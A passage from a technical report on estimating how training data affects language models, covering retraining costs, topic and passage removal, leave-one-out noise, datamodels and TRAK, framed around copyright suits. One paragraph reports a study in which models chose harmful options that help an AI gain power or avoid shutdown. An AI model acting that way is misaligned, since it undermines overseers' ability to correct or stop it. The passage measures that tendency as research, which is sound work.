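Post-training was easy to repeat because it used a fixed set of 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Commercial developers may also ask people to rate the model's own answers. A counterfactual model would give different answers, so the developer would need to collect new ratings. The developer would also have to search the post-training data for the removal set, since a conversation about *Bunny* could restore some of what the earlier filtering removed.

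### What one run costs

A standard rule of thumb is that training takes 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations. Parameters are the numbers that the model learns, mostly its weights. For each token, the program does about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Take a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is the amount of text that Wei and colleagues give for Meta's Llama 3 models:

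6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Most AI training is done on graphics processing units, or GPUs. If each one sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the run takes about 4.4 million GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, it costs roughly $9 million. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs would need about 18 days.

The table applies the same assumptions to models of other sizes.

| Parameters | Tokens | Operations | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
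|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 16,000 | $32,000 |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 million | $9 million |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 25 million | $50 million |
| 1 trillion | 30 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 125 million | $250 million |

The last two rows give a rough idea of what it might take to train a counterfactual for a very large model. Developers seldom publish the sizes of their best models, so outsiders can't do the calculation exactly. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the rule counts only that fraction.

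The assumed speed is a little optimistic. Tice and colleagues trained models of the size in the first row and report about 20,000 hours per run on Nvidia H100 GPUs, a quarter more than the table gives. At their speed, the 70-billion-parameter run would cost about $11 million. The cost is also proportional to the price of GPU time, which varies. At $4 an hour, the same run would cost $22 million.

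These figures leave out staff, failed runs, post-training and the search for the removal set. Even a simple search method can take a noticeable amount of computing. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the most demanding part of its filtering needed only 0.83% as many operations as training. But the whole filtering job took about a day and a half on 80 H100s. That is nearly 2,900 GPU-hours, or about 14% of the GPU-hours that Tice and colleagues report for training a model of the same size.

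Retraining without one novel takes about as much computation as retraining without any novels, because the developer has to train on everything else either way. An auditor who wanted a separate answer for each of the 194 works in the authors' lawsuit against OpenAI would need 194 training runs, and more to average out the noise.

Retraining costs much less when the data came late in the run. The two runs are identical until the first excerpt from the removal set, so the developer can restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state. If *Bunny* first appeared four-fifths of the way through the 70-billion-parameter run, the rest would cost less than $2 million. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) used this approach on a smaller scale, restarting a 7-billion-parameter model and training it for 150 steps with altered data. Even when they repeated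 the same steps with the same data in the same order, the results differed somewhat, which they attribute to the way training is spread over many GPUs. Restarting saves little when a large source is spread throughout the run, and it is possible only if the developer kept the right checkpoint.

### Removing a whole topic

The largest published comparisons are still far smaller than commercial training runs. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether removing text about dangerous biology would make a model safer to release to the public. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without the relevant documents. Their stricter filter removed any document that contained at least two listed technical terms, such as "pathogen". This removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in the final stage. To keep the amount of training the same, they trained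 the filtered models on some of the remaining text twice.

The filtered models did no better than random guessing when the researchers scored each possible answer to a biology question separately. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense. They also learned little of the missing knowledge when the researchers trained them further on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. This suggests they lacked the knowledge and weren't just failing to show it.

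Measuring the model's behaviour took almost as much care as filtering the data. The standard test for dangerous biology knowledge is multiple-choice with four options, so guessing should score 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. A model that had learned no dangerous biology could score well above chance this way, which would make the effect of removing the data seem smaller than it was. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone.

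The comparison shows what a broad category of text contributed, but not whether any particular source mattered. The filter must also have removed a lot of harmless biology, because the researchers chose to err on the side of removing too much. The effect also depends on how people use the model. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models could use it. A product that searches the web may therefore behave much as it did before, even after its developer retrains the underlying model on filtered data.

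Tice and colleagues tested whether text about AI affects how an AI model behaves, using the same model size and amount of training. They removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent machines and other non-human beings negatively, which made up 9.3% of the pretraining data. They gave the filtered model and an ordinary one thousands of scenarios with two options, one of which was harmful but would help an AI gain power or avoid being shut down. The ordinary model chose the harmful option 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. On a second set of questions, drawn from textbooks, the figures were 40% and 22%.

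The experiment can't isolate the effect of stories about bad AI systems, because the filter also removed most neutral discussion of AI. A model that picked at random would choose the harmful option half the time, so the 45% rate may reflect near-random choices more than a tendency toward harm. The paper's error bars cover eight ways of presenting each question, not repeated training runs, because the researchers could afford only one run per model. Noise probably doesn't fully explain differences this large, but quantifying that would require more runs.

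### Removing particular passages

Most complaints about training data concern a specific text, such as a book or a leaked exam, rather than a whole topic. To study these cases, Wei and colleagues trained pairs of models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. One model in each pair was trained only on that text. The other model's training data also included inserted book and Wikipedia passages, biographies, chats and test questions. The insertions made up just 0.08% of the smaller dataset.

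They also chose at random how many times each text would appear: never, once, or 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Texts that never appeared serve as a comparison group for those that did, so a single run contains thousands of small experiments and the design needs far fewer training runs than it might seem to. A developer could do something similar during an ordinary run by leaving out a random selection of books. This would give good evidence about how training on a typical book affects a model's ability to reproduce it. It would give little evidence about how the whole collection affects the model's writing, because that one model would have learned from all the remaining books. The developer would also have to plan the experiment before training, so an auditor who arrives afterward couldn't set it up.

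Training on a text didn't guarantee a lasting effect. When the researchers inserted texts only during the first quarter of a run, the finished 1-billion-parameter model no longer showed signs of having memorised them. When they inserted the same texts only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when they spread them through the whole run. A provenance record that listed the texts but not their timing would be the same whether they were inserted early or late.

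Whether an effect appeared also depended on the measure. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on a Wikipedia passage four times predicted that passage measurably better than passages it had never been trained on. But a test of word-for-word reproduction showed no difference until the passage had appeared 16 times. In *Kadrey*, comparing losses might likewise have detected an effect that the experts missed when they tried to make Llama reproduce the books.

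The leaked test questions had an equally uneven effect. On three benchmarks, seeing a question and its answer just once raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the leaked questions, but mostly didn't help with other questions from the same benchmark. When the researchers changed the format of one common-sense test, models did worse on leaked questions than on new ones. If a developer advertised a high benchmark score, an auditor could use a retrained model to measure how much of it came from leaked questions, but would have to use the original test in its original format.

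### What a model can learn from the remaining text

Even after an auditor tries to remove something from the training data, a model can sometimes learn it from the remaining text. Linguists first noticed this with grammar. In odd English phrases like "a beautiful five days", "a" comes before a plural. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed every example of this construction they could identify from the training data of small models. The models still learned that such phrases were acceptable, apparently from related constructions.

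Models don't always learn from indirect examples. In one experiment cited in *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), models learned to use made-up words from direct examples but not from indirect ones. The paper also cites a study in which Dai and colleagues removed sentences that didn't contain a construction but had helped the model learn it, according to an attribution method. This lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences, which is fairly direct evidence that the related text mattered.

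Results for facts are similar. Nadkarni and colleagues studied facts, such as "Paris is the capital of France", that a model had learned during a particular stretch of training. They retrained the model from the start of that stretch, replacing every document that mentioned both terms in a fact, such as Paris and France. Accuracy fell, but it was still 31 to 67 percentage points above what the model would have scored by always giving the most common answer. The model failed to learn the facts at all only when they replaced every document that mentioned either term, which meant replacing 17% to 44% of the documents, compared with at most 5% for the narrower filter.

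This may be partly because the models had already seen some of the facts before the stretch began. They might also have combined clues from several documents. Oji and colleagues concluded something similar about Persian. Removing every sentence that contained both halves of a fact took out only 0.6% of the Persian text and left some trace of the facts, so they also tried removing every sentence that mentioned a fact's subject.

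Longer questions make the problem worse, because there may be no obvious pair of names to search for. Nadkarni and colleagues used two search methods to find documents relevant to science exam questions and then replaced those documents. With keyword search, a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the questions it had just learned to answer fell from 90% to 48%. With a neural network that matched texts by meaning, it fell only to 59%. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 25%, so both methods probably missed a lot of useful text.

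Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) report a much cleaner removal in *Knowledgeless Language Models*. They replaced the names of people, places and organisations throughout the training data with labels like "PERSON184", although their software missed 10–13% of names. Ordinary models answered between 11% and 40% of factual questions from memory, but models trained on the altered text answered less than 4%. This seems to show that an imperfect filter can still remove nearly all the relevant knowledge. However, their usual procedure also replaces the names in test questions, which makes a question such as where "PERSON184" was born impossible to answer. If they followed that procedure here, the scores would have been low whatever the models had learned.

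If the retrained model still has the ability being tested, the auditor needs to work out why. If it learned the plot of *Bunny* from a pirated copy that the search missed, it isn't the counterfactual model the auditor asked for. If it learned the plot from reviews that the auditor chose to keep, the retraining worked, and the model would have known the plot anyway. The scores are the same in both cases, so to tell them apart the auditor has to search the remaining data again, or widen the removal set in steps and see when the ability disappears.

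Widening the removal set can take out so much text that the model differs in many ways unrelated to the facts being tested. Nadkarni and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that removed 30% of the dataset by deleting every document containing the key terms from a set of factual questions. In their own experiments, they checked for unrelated changes by testing facts they hadn't targeted, and accuracy on those barely changed.

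### Retraining smaller models instead

Developers often test a change in data on small models, called proxies, and assume that a large model would respond the same way. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) tested that assumption by training models with between 40 million and 760 million parameters on ten datasets, such as Wikipedia, and measuring their losses on six test sets. The datasets that gave a small model a low loss generally gave the largest model a low loss too. This was true even for proxies with 57 million parameters, which took 175 times less compute to train.

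If the same ratio worked for the 70-billion-parameter model, a pair of proxies would cost about $100,000, which even a small group of authors might be able to raise. They would still need suitable training data, though they might use public datasets.

The proxies were useful even on two benchmarks where they scored no better than random guessing, because their losses still rose and fell with those of the largest model. An auditor using proxies should therefore measure loss where possible, since a benchmark score may not change until a model is large enough to do the task.

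An auditor has several reasons to be careful with this result. The largest model in the study had 760 million parameters, and the 70-billion-parameter run would need roughly 90,000 times as much computing. The ten datasets were also very different from each other, whereas an audit normally compares two nearly identical datasets. Proxies that can tell Wikipedia from other sources may not detect the absence of one publisher's books. Finally, a strong correlation shows which dataset is better for the large model but not by how much, which a court would want to know when assessing damages.

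For the smallest proxies, the correlation was also weaker on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA, than on other measures. In a separate experiment, Khaddaj and colleagues used proxies to choose training data for the 760-million-parameter model. The chosen data always beat random data, but the advantage began to shrink once the proxy used about a quarter of the full model's compute.

Small proxy models are especially unsuitable for measuring memorisation. Wei and colleagues found that their 8-billion-parameter model memorised texts after fewer repetitions than their 1-billion-parameter model, so a small proxy could miss copying that occurs in the real model. But they also found that a model memorises a text better when the rest of the dataset is smaller. Because people normally train proxies on less data, a proxy could also overstate copying, and there is no reason to expect the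 two errors to cancel out. Proxies can also be misleading about grammar. When Sindlinger and colleagues filtered out sentences with words like "anymore", accuracy on such words fell by 16 points in their smallest training run and 32 points in their largest.

Proxy models can't be used to measure abilities they lack. Tice and colleagues used simple two-option questions because their models couldn't use tools or carry out long tasks. As a result, the study couldn't test whether text about AI would lead a more capable model to sabotage its work. The same problem would affect the market dilution argument in *Kadrey*. A small model can't write a saleable romance novel whether or not it has trained on books, so comparing novels from small models trained with and without books would show nothing. Comparing the models' loss on unpublished fiction could show whether books help a model predict fiction,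 but an expert would need models that can write the novels to estimate how many sales the writers had lost.

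## Removing one item at a time

Most of the experiments described so far removed a whole topic or source, but a claimant usually wants to know about one work. The leave-one-out effect is the change in the behaviour measure when the developer removes one item and retrains. It is calculated with the earlier formula, using a removal set of one item.

The item could be a sentence, a web page or a novel, as long as everyone agrees on the unit. The idea is older than language models. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) trace it to robust statistics and privacy research, among other fields, in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) calls the idea the "conceptual gold standard" for measuring how training examples shape a model.

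Removing one item at a time would appeal to claimants. If Mona Awad could compare ChatGPT with a version trained on everything except *Bunny*, nobody else's books could explain the difference. She wouldn't have to organise with other authors or argue about her share of a joint effect.

The effect of one item is hard to measure and easy to misread. Sindlinger and colleagues mention two objections: the measurement is very sensitive to the randomness of retraining, and it tends to miss the effects of groups of items. Either problem can make a work look as though it contributed nothing.

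### How much scores vary between identical runs

Several groups have measured training noise by repeating a run with different seeds. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, varying only the initial weights. The standard deviation of their scores was 0.21 percentage points on HellaSwag, a common-sense test with about 10,000 questions, and 2.15 points on COPA, which has only 100 questions.

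An average over several benchmarks usually varies less than a score on a single benchmark. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three models with 3 billion parameters averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, a standard deviation of about 0.25. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports a standard deviation of only 0.1 for an average over ten tasks, but its three runs shared the first 90% of their training. Even with that shared training, scores on one of the tasks had a standard deviation of 0.9.

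Some training is much noisier. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning runs in which changing the seed mattered about twice as much as the choice of 1,000 test questions, which alone gave a margin of error of 3.4 points. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares ten seeds at each of five model sizes and concludes that training is largely stable, with some exceptions.

An auditor may be able to estimate the noise without repeating the training run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that the score of a model with 1 billion parameters on one science test moved within a range of 1.7 points over its last 30 checkpoints. They also trained 20 models with different initial weights or data orders. The benchmarks that varied most late in a run also tended to vary most between runs. A developer's saved checkpoints should therefore give a rough idea of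 which benchmarks are too noisy to use.

### How many runs it takes to detect one book

Suppose an auditor trains n models with a book and n without it, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ. The difference between the two group averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n), which is roughly how far chance will typically move it from the true effect. Under the usual 5% rule, the auditor reports an effect only if the difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true effect δ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it:

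δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n)

Solving for n gives the number of runs in each group:

n = 2 × 2.80² × σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7 σ²/δ²

Meta's expert witness in *Kadrey* put the effect of a single book at less than 0.06%. If that means 0.06 percentage points, and σ is 0.3 points, the auditor needs about 392 runs with the book (15.7 × 25) and 392 without it. At the earlier estimate of $9 million per run for a 70-billion-parameter model, the 784 runs would cost about $7 billion. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, they would cost $25 million. The formula divides by the square of the effect, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many runs.

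The table applies the formula to the noise that Madaan and colleagues measured on individual benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions | Standard deviation between seeds (points) | Runs per group to detect 0.06 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 190 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.41 | 730 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.57 | 1,400 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 0.80 | 2,800 |
| COPA | 100 | 2.15 | 20,000 |

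The format of a test, like its length, affects how many runs are needed. The models did little better than guessing on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, when they had to choose a letter from A to D. When Madaan and colleagues scored the text of each answer instead, the models did better and the standard deviation fell to 0.22, which would reduce the number of runs needed to about 210 per group.

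An expert who trains only a few models can learn very little about effects this small. With three runs in each group and σ at 0.3, the experiment has about a 6% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 points and a 5% chance of a false alarm if the book has no effect, so it hardly distinguishes the two cases. Even if the group averages were equal, the result would be compatible with an effect of up to about 0.5 points in either direction. A finding of "no different from noise" is therefore weak evidence unless the expert also states how many runs there were and how large an effect the experiment could have missed.

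The auditor can reduce the number of runs by pairing models by seed, as Bouadi and colleagues did in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining*. The ordinary models' average varied by 0.5 points across seeds, but the gain from the method under test was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, a standard deviation of about 0.12. By the same reasoning as above, the auditor needs 7.85 s²/δ² pairs, where s is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. If the effect of a book were as steady as that gain, about 30 pairs would be enough. Three seeds are far too few to make this estimate reliable, but the possible reduction in runs is large enough that an auditor should try a few pairs first.

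Researchers have done this properly only on a very small scale. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a test in which researchers randomly picked 50 of 1,024 short training texts to remove one at a time. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one small GPT-2 model on all the texts and 50 models that each lacked one of the picked texts, with the same starting weights and data order. Measuring the 50 texts took 2,550 training runs.

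Noise can hide the effect of removing a single item even in tiny datasets, where each item makes up a much larger share of the data than a novel does of ChatGPT's training data. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) trained image classifiers on 500 pictures and measured how removing one picture changed the loss on another. For each pair, they calculated a p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one measured if the removal had no effect. When the initial weights varied, the p-values averaged 0.69. A few pairs showed consistent effects, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution only for pairs like these.

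Training the finished model a little longer without the item avoids a full retraining. But the result may reflect the extra training instead of the missing item, especially if the original run stopped before the model had converged, according to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024). The paper describes averaging the leave-one-out effect over many retrainings as the more standard approach.

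### Using the same models for every item

Training separate models for each item is wasteful, because one model trained without *Bunny* and several other books can serve as the comparison for all of them. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) introduced a method that avoids this waste. They trained many image classifiers on random subsets of the data, then compared the models trained with a given item to those trained without it. They describe the estimates as essentially as accurate as true leave-one-out effects.

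Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, applied the method to text. They took about 2.1 million documents from each of three collections and trained 400 small models per collection, each on a random quarter of the documents. Any one document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300. Its counterfactual memorisation is the difference between the two groups' average accuracy at predicting its next words:

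memorisation of x = average accuracy on x (trained with x) − average accuracy on x (trained without x)

Here a positive score means training on the document helped. Zhang and colleagues chose this design because comparing a single pair of models was too noisy. They used the same 400 models to score every document in the collection, and rankings from separate groups of 96 models already agreed closely.

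This does more to lower the cost per item than to make small effects detectable. With 100 models in one group and 300 in the other, the smallest effect an auditor could detect 80% of the time is about 0.32σ, or roughly 0.1 benchmark points if σ is 0.3. That is still larger than the expert's 0.06. The true minimum would be larger still, because the models also differ in the rest of their data.

Scoring so many documents also risks false positives. If none of the 2.1 million documents had any effect, a test at the 5% level would still flag about 100,000 of them. A claimant should therefore name the work before seeing the scores, or the auditor should use a much stricter threshold.

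### A book's effect on its own sentences

Zhang and colleagues could detect the effects of single documents because they measured how well each model predicted the document itself. Models trained on a news report about a suspended Texas student predicted 28 percentage points more of its words correctly than models that weren't. For an announcement in capital letters, the difference was 65 points. These differences are probably much larger than they would be for a commercial model, because the researchers used small models and ran through the data 60 times. Still, they are hundreds of times larger than the change Meta's expert reported on benchmarks.

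Training on a single book can greatly change the probability a model assigns to the book's sentences without changing its benchmark score. Wei and colleagues inserted passages and test questions into training data, and their models memorised many of them, but the insertions did not make the models worse on general tests.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, found much the same when they ran ten experiments by altering 1.8% of a model's training data. Overall performance hardly changed, but tests aimed at the altered data often showed clear effects. Including benchmark questions four times in training raised the model's score on them by about one point, and including them 144 times raised it by 19 points.

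Measures based on probability also tend to be less noisy, because they register small changes that don't turn a wrong answer into a right one. Madaan and colleagues divided the average score on each benchmark by its standard deviation across seeds. For ARC-Challenge, this ratio was 46 when they counted correct answers and 382 when they used probabilities. If removing a book changed both measures by the same proportion, the probability measure would need about 70 times fewer runs to detect the change, though the proportions may well differ. Heineman and colleagues also recommend this kind of measure after comparing many models.

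As with verbatim copying, a change in the probability of *Bunny*'s own sentences wouldn't show that the book made ChatGPT better at writing other novels. When Zhang and colleagues looked at how single training documents affected a model's predictions of articles outside the training data, most effects were close to zero. The largest were between almost identical articles.

### Estimating the effect from one run

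Comparing many models gives an average, which is less useful to someone complaining about a particular product. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) estimates memorisation in one existing model using its checkpoints.

A method from economics called difference-in-differences can estimate how much training on certain passages improved a model's predictions of them. The auditor measures how much better the model predicts those passages at a later checkpoint than at the one just before it trained on them, then subtracts the improvement on passages that were never in the training data. If the average log-probability rises by 30 for the first group and 22 for the second, the estimate is 8. The method assumes that both groups would have improved equally if the model had not trained on the first. For a novel, the auditor would need comparable fiction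 that the model never saw, because a model may improve at different speeds on fiction and on web pages.

Lesci and colleagues applied this method to Pythia, a family of public models with up to 12 billion parameters. As in the experiments by Wei and colleagues, larger models memorised more, and much of the memorisation faded during training. The estimates are averages over groups of passages that the model saw at about the same time, because its predictions of a single passage may improve for unrelated reasons. An author with one short work therefore can't get a reliable answer this way. The method also measures only how well the model predicts the passages themselves, so it can't replace retraining for claims about the model's general ability.

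Bordt and Pawelczyk's approach suggests a way for many claimants to share one retrained model. Before the main run, they tested for interactions between their ten experiments by further training existing checkpoints, and found only negligible ones. In the writers' case against OpenAI, an auditor could similarly remove all 194 works at once and compare the original and retrained models' losses on each work's sentences. This would come close to a separate leave-one-out experiment for any work that the others in the set didn't help the model predict. A novel and its sequel would not meet that condition. On a shared benchmark, the comparison would also give only one number for all 194 works.

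### When every copy has an effect of zero

Even with unlimited training runs, leave-one-out effects can mislead. Suppose 100 websites carry nearly identical copies of a passage from *Bunny*, and any one copy is enough for the model to learn to recite it. Removing one copy leaves 99, so the model still recites the passage. The leave-one-out effect of each copy is therefore zero, and so is their sum, even though the model would stop reciting the passage if all 100 copies were removed.

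This is overdetermination, where several items are each sufficient for a behaviour, so removing any one changes nothing. Models often need more than one copy to memorise a text, but if this model needed 16, an auditor could still remove 84 of the 100 copies before noticing any difference. Each website's owner could truthfully say that their copy made no difference, and whether that should excuse any of them is a legal question.

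Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, found this problem in ordinary web data. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token sequences that the models could complete word for word when given the first half. They then removed every exact copy of these sequences from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models could still complete up to 40% of the removed sequences.

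The sequences survived largely because near-copies of them remained in the training data. Liu and colleagues checked a random selection of the surviving sequences and found near-copies of every one. When they instead removed any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a sequence, only about 1% survived. Many of those were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated another of Liu and colleagues' experiments, and their model completed 74.4% of the test sequences even though none appeared word for word in its training data.

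Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured how near-copies hide each other's effects. They fine-tuned 1,000 models on random halves of a set of questions and answers. Some answers were unique, and others came in five versions that differed by a word or so. Including a unique item lowered the loss on it by 1.410 on average, but including an item with near-copies lowered it by only 0.495. Yet the models showed more memorisation of the items with near-copies, matching the original answers about five times as closely on a standard measure of overlap.

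In their results, the most influential training item had about nine times as much effect as the runner-up for a unique item, but only 1.3 times as much for an item with near-copies. This suggests that an auditor who finds several items with similar effects on the same passage should suspect that they are masking each other's contributions, and remove them together.

An early text can also lose its effect because later ones teach the same things. Wang and colleagues give the example of a text about quantum computing followed by many similar ones.

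The choice of method affects how much of this an auditor sees. Suppose there are five copies and any one is enough to produce the full effect. The leave-one-out effect of each is zero when the other four stay in the data. But a random quarter of the data leaves out all four of the others about 32% of the time, so Zhang and colleagues' method would give each copy about a third of the full effect. That is useful for finding redundant items, but it doesn't measure what would have happened if one copy had been missing from the full dataset.

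The effects of removing items one at a time can also add up to more than the effect of removing them together. If a model can answer a question only by combining facts from two documents, removing either one makes it fail just as removing both would, so the two separate effects add up to twice the joint effect. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions* adds a term for each pair of items to correct such sums. In tests on six combinations of dataset and model, its estimates tracked the results of removing groups and retraining much better than earlier influence-based methods did.

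The safest check is still to remove groups of items and retrain. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, trained 270 small models with different groups of sentences removed. An auditor who suspects overdetermination could again remove progressively larger groups. This works when it is obvious which items belong together. When it isn't, the auditor can't test every possible group, because even 100 items can form about 10³⁰ groups, too many to retrain a model for each.

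## Datamodels: predicting a model from its training set

An auditor can't retrain a model for every possible group of items, but they can retrain for a random sample of groups and use the results to predict the rest. A datamodel is a simple function that makes those predictions. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method and tested it on image classifiers small enough to train in seconds.

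### Fitting the function

The method has four steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all the same size, such as half of it.
2. Train a new model from scratch on each subset.
3. Record the behaviour measure of each model on one query, such as its loss on a page of *Bunny*.
4. Fit a function that predicts this measure from which items were in the subset.

The function ignores what the items contain. Let xᵢ be 1 if item i was in the subset and 0 if it wasn't. A linear datamodel is then:

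predicted behaviour = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ

Here θ₀ is a baseline and each θᵢ is a coefficient, the amount that item i adds when it is present. To predict the effect of removing several items, the auditor adds up their coefficients and reverses the sign. Fitting the function means finding the coefficients that minimise:

average of (predicted − measured)² + λ × (|θ₁| + |θ₂| + … + |θₙ|)

The first term is the prediction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most coefficients to exactly zero, on the assumption that most items have no effect on a given query. λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ilyas and colleagues got worse predictions from 300,000 trained models without the penalty than from 10,000 with the best λ.

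The numbers 2, 4, 6 and 20 from the first section make a small example. The model predicts the mean of its training data, and there are six ways to train it on half of them:

| Training subset | Model's prediction |
|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 3 |
| 2 and 6 | 4 |
| 2 and 20 | 11 |
| 4 and 6 | 5 |
| 4 and 20 | 12 |
| 6 and 20 | 13 |

A baseline of 4, with coefficients of −1 for the 2, 0 for the 4, +1 for the 6 and +8 for the 20, fits all six results exactly. For example, it gives 4 + 1 + 8 = 13 for the 6 and the 20. A baseline of 0 with coefficients of 1, 2, 3 and 10 fits just as well, but the penalty favours the first version because the sizes of its coefficients add up to 10 instead of 16.

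### The original experiments

Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs. Each run took 17 seconds on one GPU, so the 300,000 runs took about 1,400 GPU-hours, or less than $3,000 at $2 an hour. They also trained 1.5 million models on 10% subsets, 750,000 on 20% subsets and 600,000 on 75% subsets. They measured behaviour as the model's score for the correct class minus its score for the highest-scoring wrong class.

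They then drew new random halves, trained 100 models on each and averaged the results. The correlation between predicted and measured behaviour was above 0.99. This is partly because the correlation pools many test photographs, some easier than others, but the match was also strong for the individual photographs they plotted.

Removing particular images from the full dataset is closer to what an audit needs. Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 images, chosen in five different ways, and retrained. The predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a dataset of satellite images.

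They also used datamodels to search for the smallest group of training images whose removal would make models misclassify a given test photograph. For about half of the 300 test photographs, removing 250 images or fewer was enough, and for a fifth, removing fewer than 40 was. Retraining without the group confirmed the misclassification in over 90% of cases. Leave-one-out would probably have missed most of these groups, since no single image in a group needs to have much effect on its own.

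A party to a lawsuit could misuse this kind of search. The search looks through the entire dataset, after the fact, for the items most damaging to one result. If a similar search found 200 documents that changed one of ChatGPT's answers, that wouldn't show that their authors had much effect on the model in general.

### The linear datamodeling score

The near-perfect correlations came from an enormous number of training runs, and researchers wanted a way to compare methods that needed less computation. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS) in *TRAK*. They trained five models on each of 100 random halves of the data and averaged the five models' outputs on a query. For each half, they also added up the scores that an attribution method gave to the items in it. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the 100 averages and the 100 sums, which compares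 only their rankings. It is 1 if the method ranks the halves correctly and about 0 if its scores are random. Researchers usually average the LDS over many queries.

An LDS can be translated into how often a method correctly predicts which of two random subsets will produce the higher result. If predictions and results follow bell curves, a method with an LDS of 0.3 is right about 60% of the time, and its predictions account for about 10% of the variation in the results. With an LDS of 0.9, it is right about 86% of the time and accounts for about 82% of the variation. An auditor could reasonably use a method that scores 0.3 to find candidates for a retraining experiment, but not to estimate the effect of one author's work. A method that scores 0.9 gives much better evidence about which subsets matter more, but it could still get the size of every effect wrong, because LDS measures only whether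 the predictions are in the right order.

Training noise also lowers the score, even for a perfect method. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, compared the variation that comes from seeds with the variation that comes from changing the subset. On CIFAR-10 the ratio of the two variances was 3.43. If λ now stands for this ratio and R for the number of seeds per subset, the highest possible ordinary correlation is:

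1 / √(1 + λ/R) = 1 / √(1 + 3.43/5) ≈ 0.77

This corresponds to an LDS of about 0.75. The ratio was only 0.19 for a language model fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence answers a question, and 0.39 for GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, so the ceiling there is above 0.95. An expert who reports an LDS should therefore also report the noise, so that the court can tell whether a low score is due to a poor method or a noisy test.

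Vary and colleagues also show how to correct for noise with as few as two seeds per subset. In their tests, this correction cut the number of training runs needed for the standard five-seed score by a factor of two to five. They have released the results of 28,000 runs on three tasks, so anyone can check a method on those tasks without training any models. This helps screen out bad methods, but a good score on photographs doesn't show that a method works on the model in dispute.

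### TRAK: a cheaper approximation

Park and colleagues designed TRAK to get predictions like a datamodel's from a handful of models. It works as follows:

1. Train a few models on random subsets of the data.
2. For the query and every training item, compute the gradient, a list of how much the model's output on that text or image would change if each weight changed slightly. Then treat the model as if its outputs changed in a straight line with its weights.
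3. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix to shrink it from millions of numbers to a few thousand. This roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are.
4. The simplified model is a logistic regression, so estimate the effect of removing each item with a formula that statisticians have used for such models since 1981.
5. Average over the trained models and set the smallest scores to zero.

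For a single model, the score of item i in the fourth step is:

score of i = g(query)ᵀ (GᵀG)⁻¹ g(i) × (1 − pᵢ)

Here g is a shrunken gradient, G stacks the gradients of all the training items, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to item i's correct label. An item scores highly if its gradient resembles the query's in ways that few other items share, and if the model doesn't predict the item's correct label confidently.

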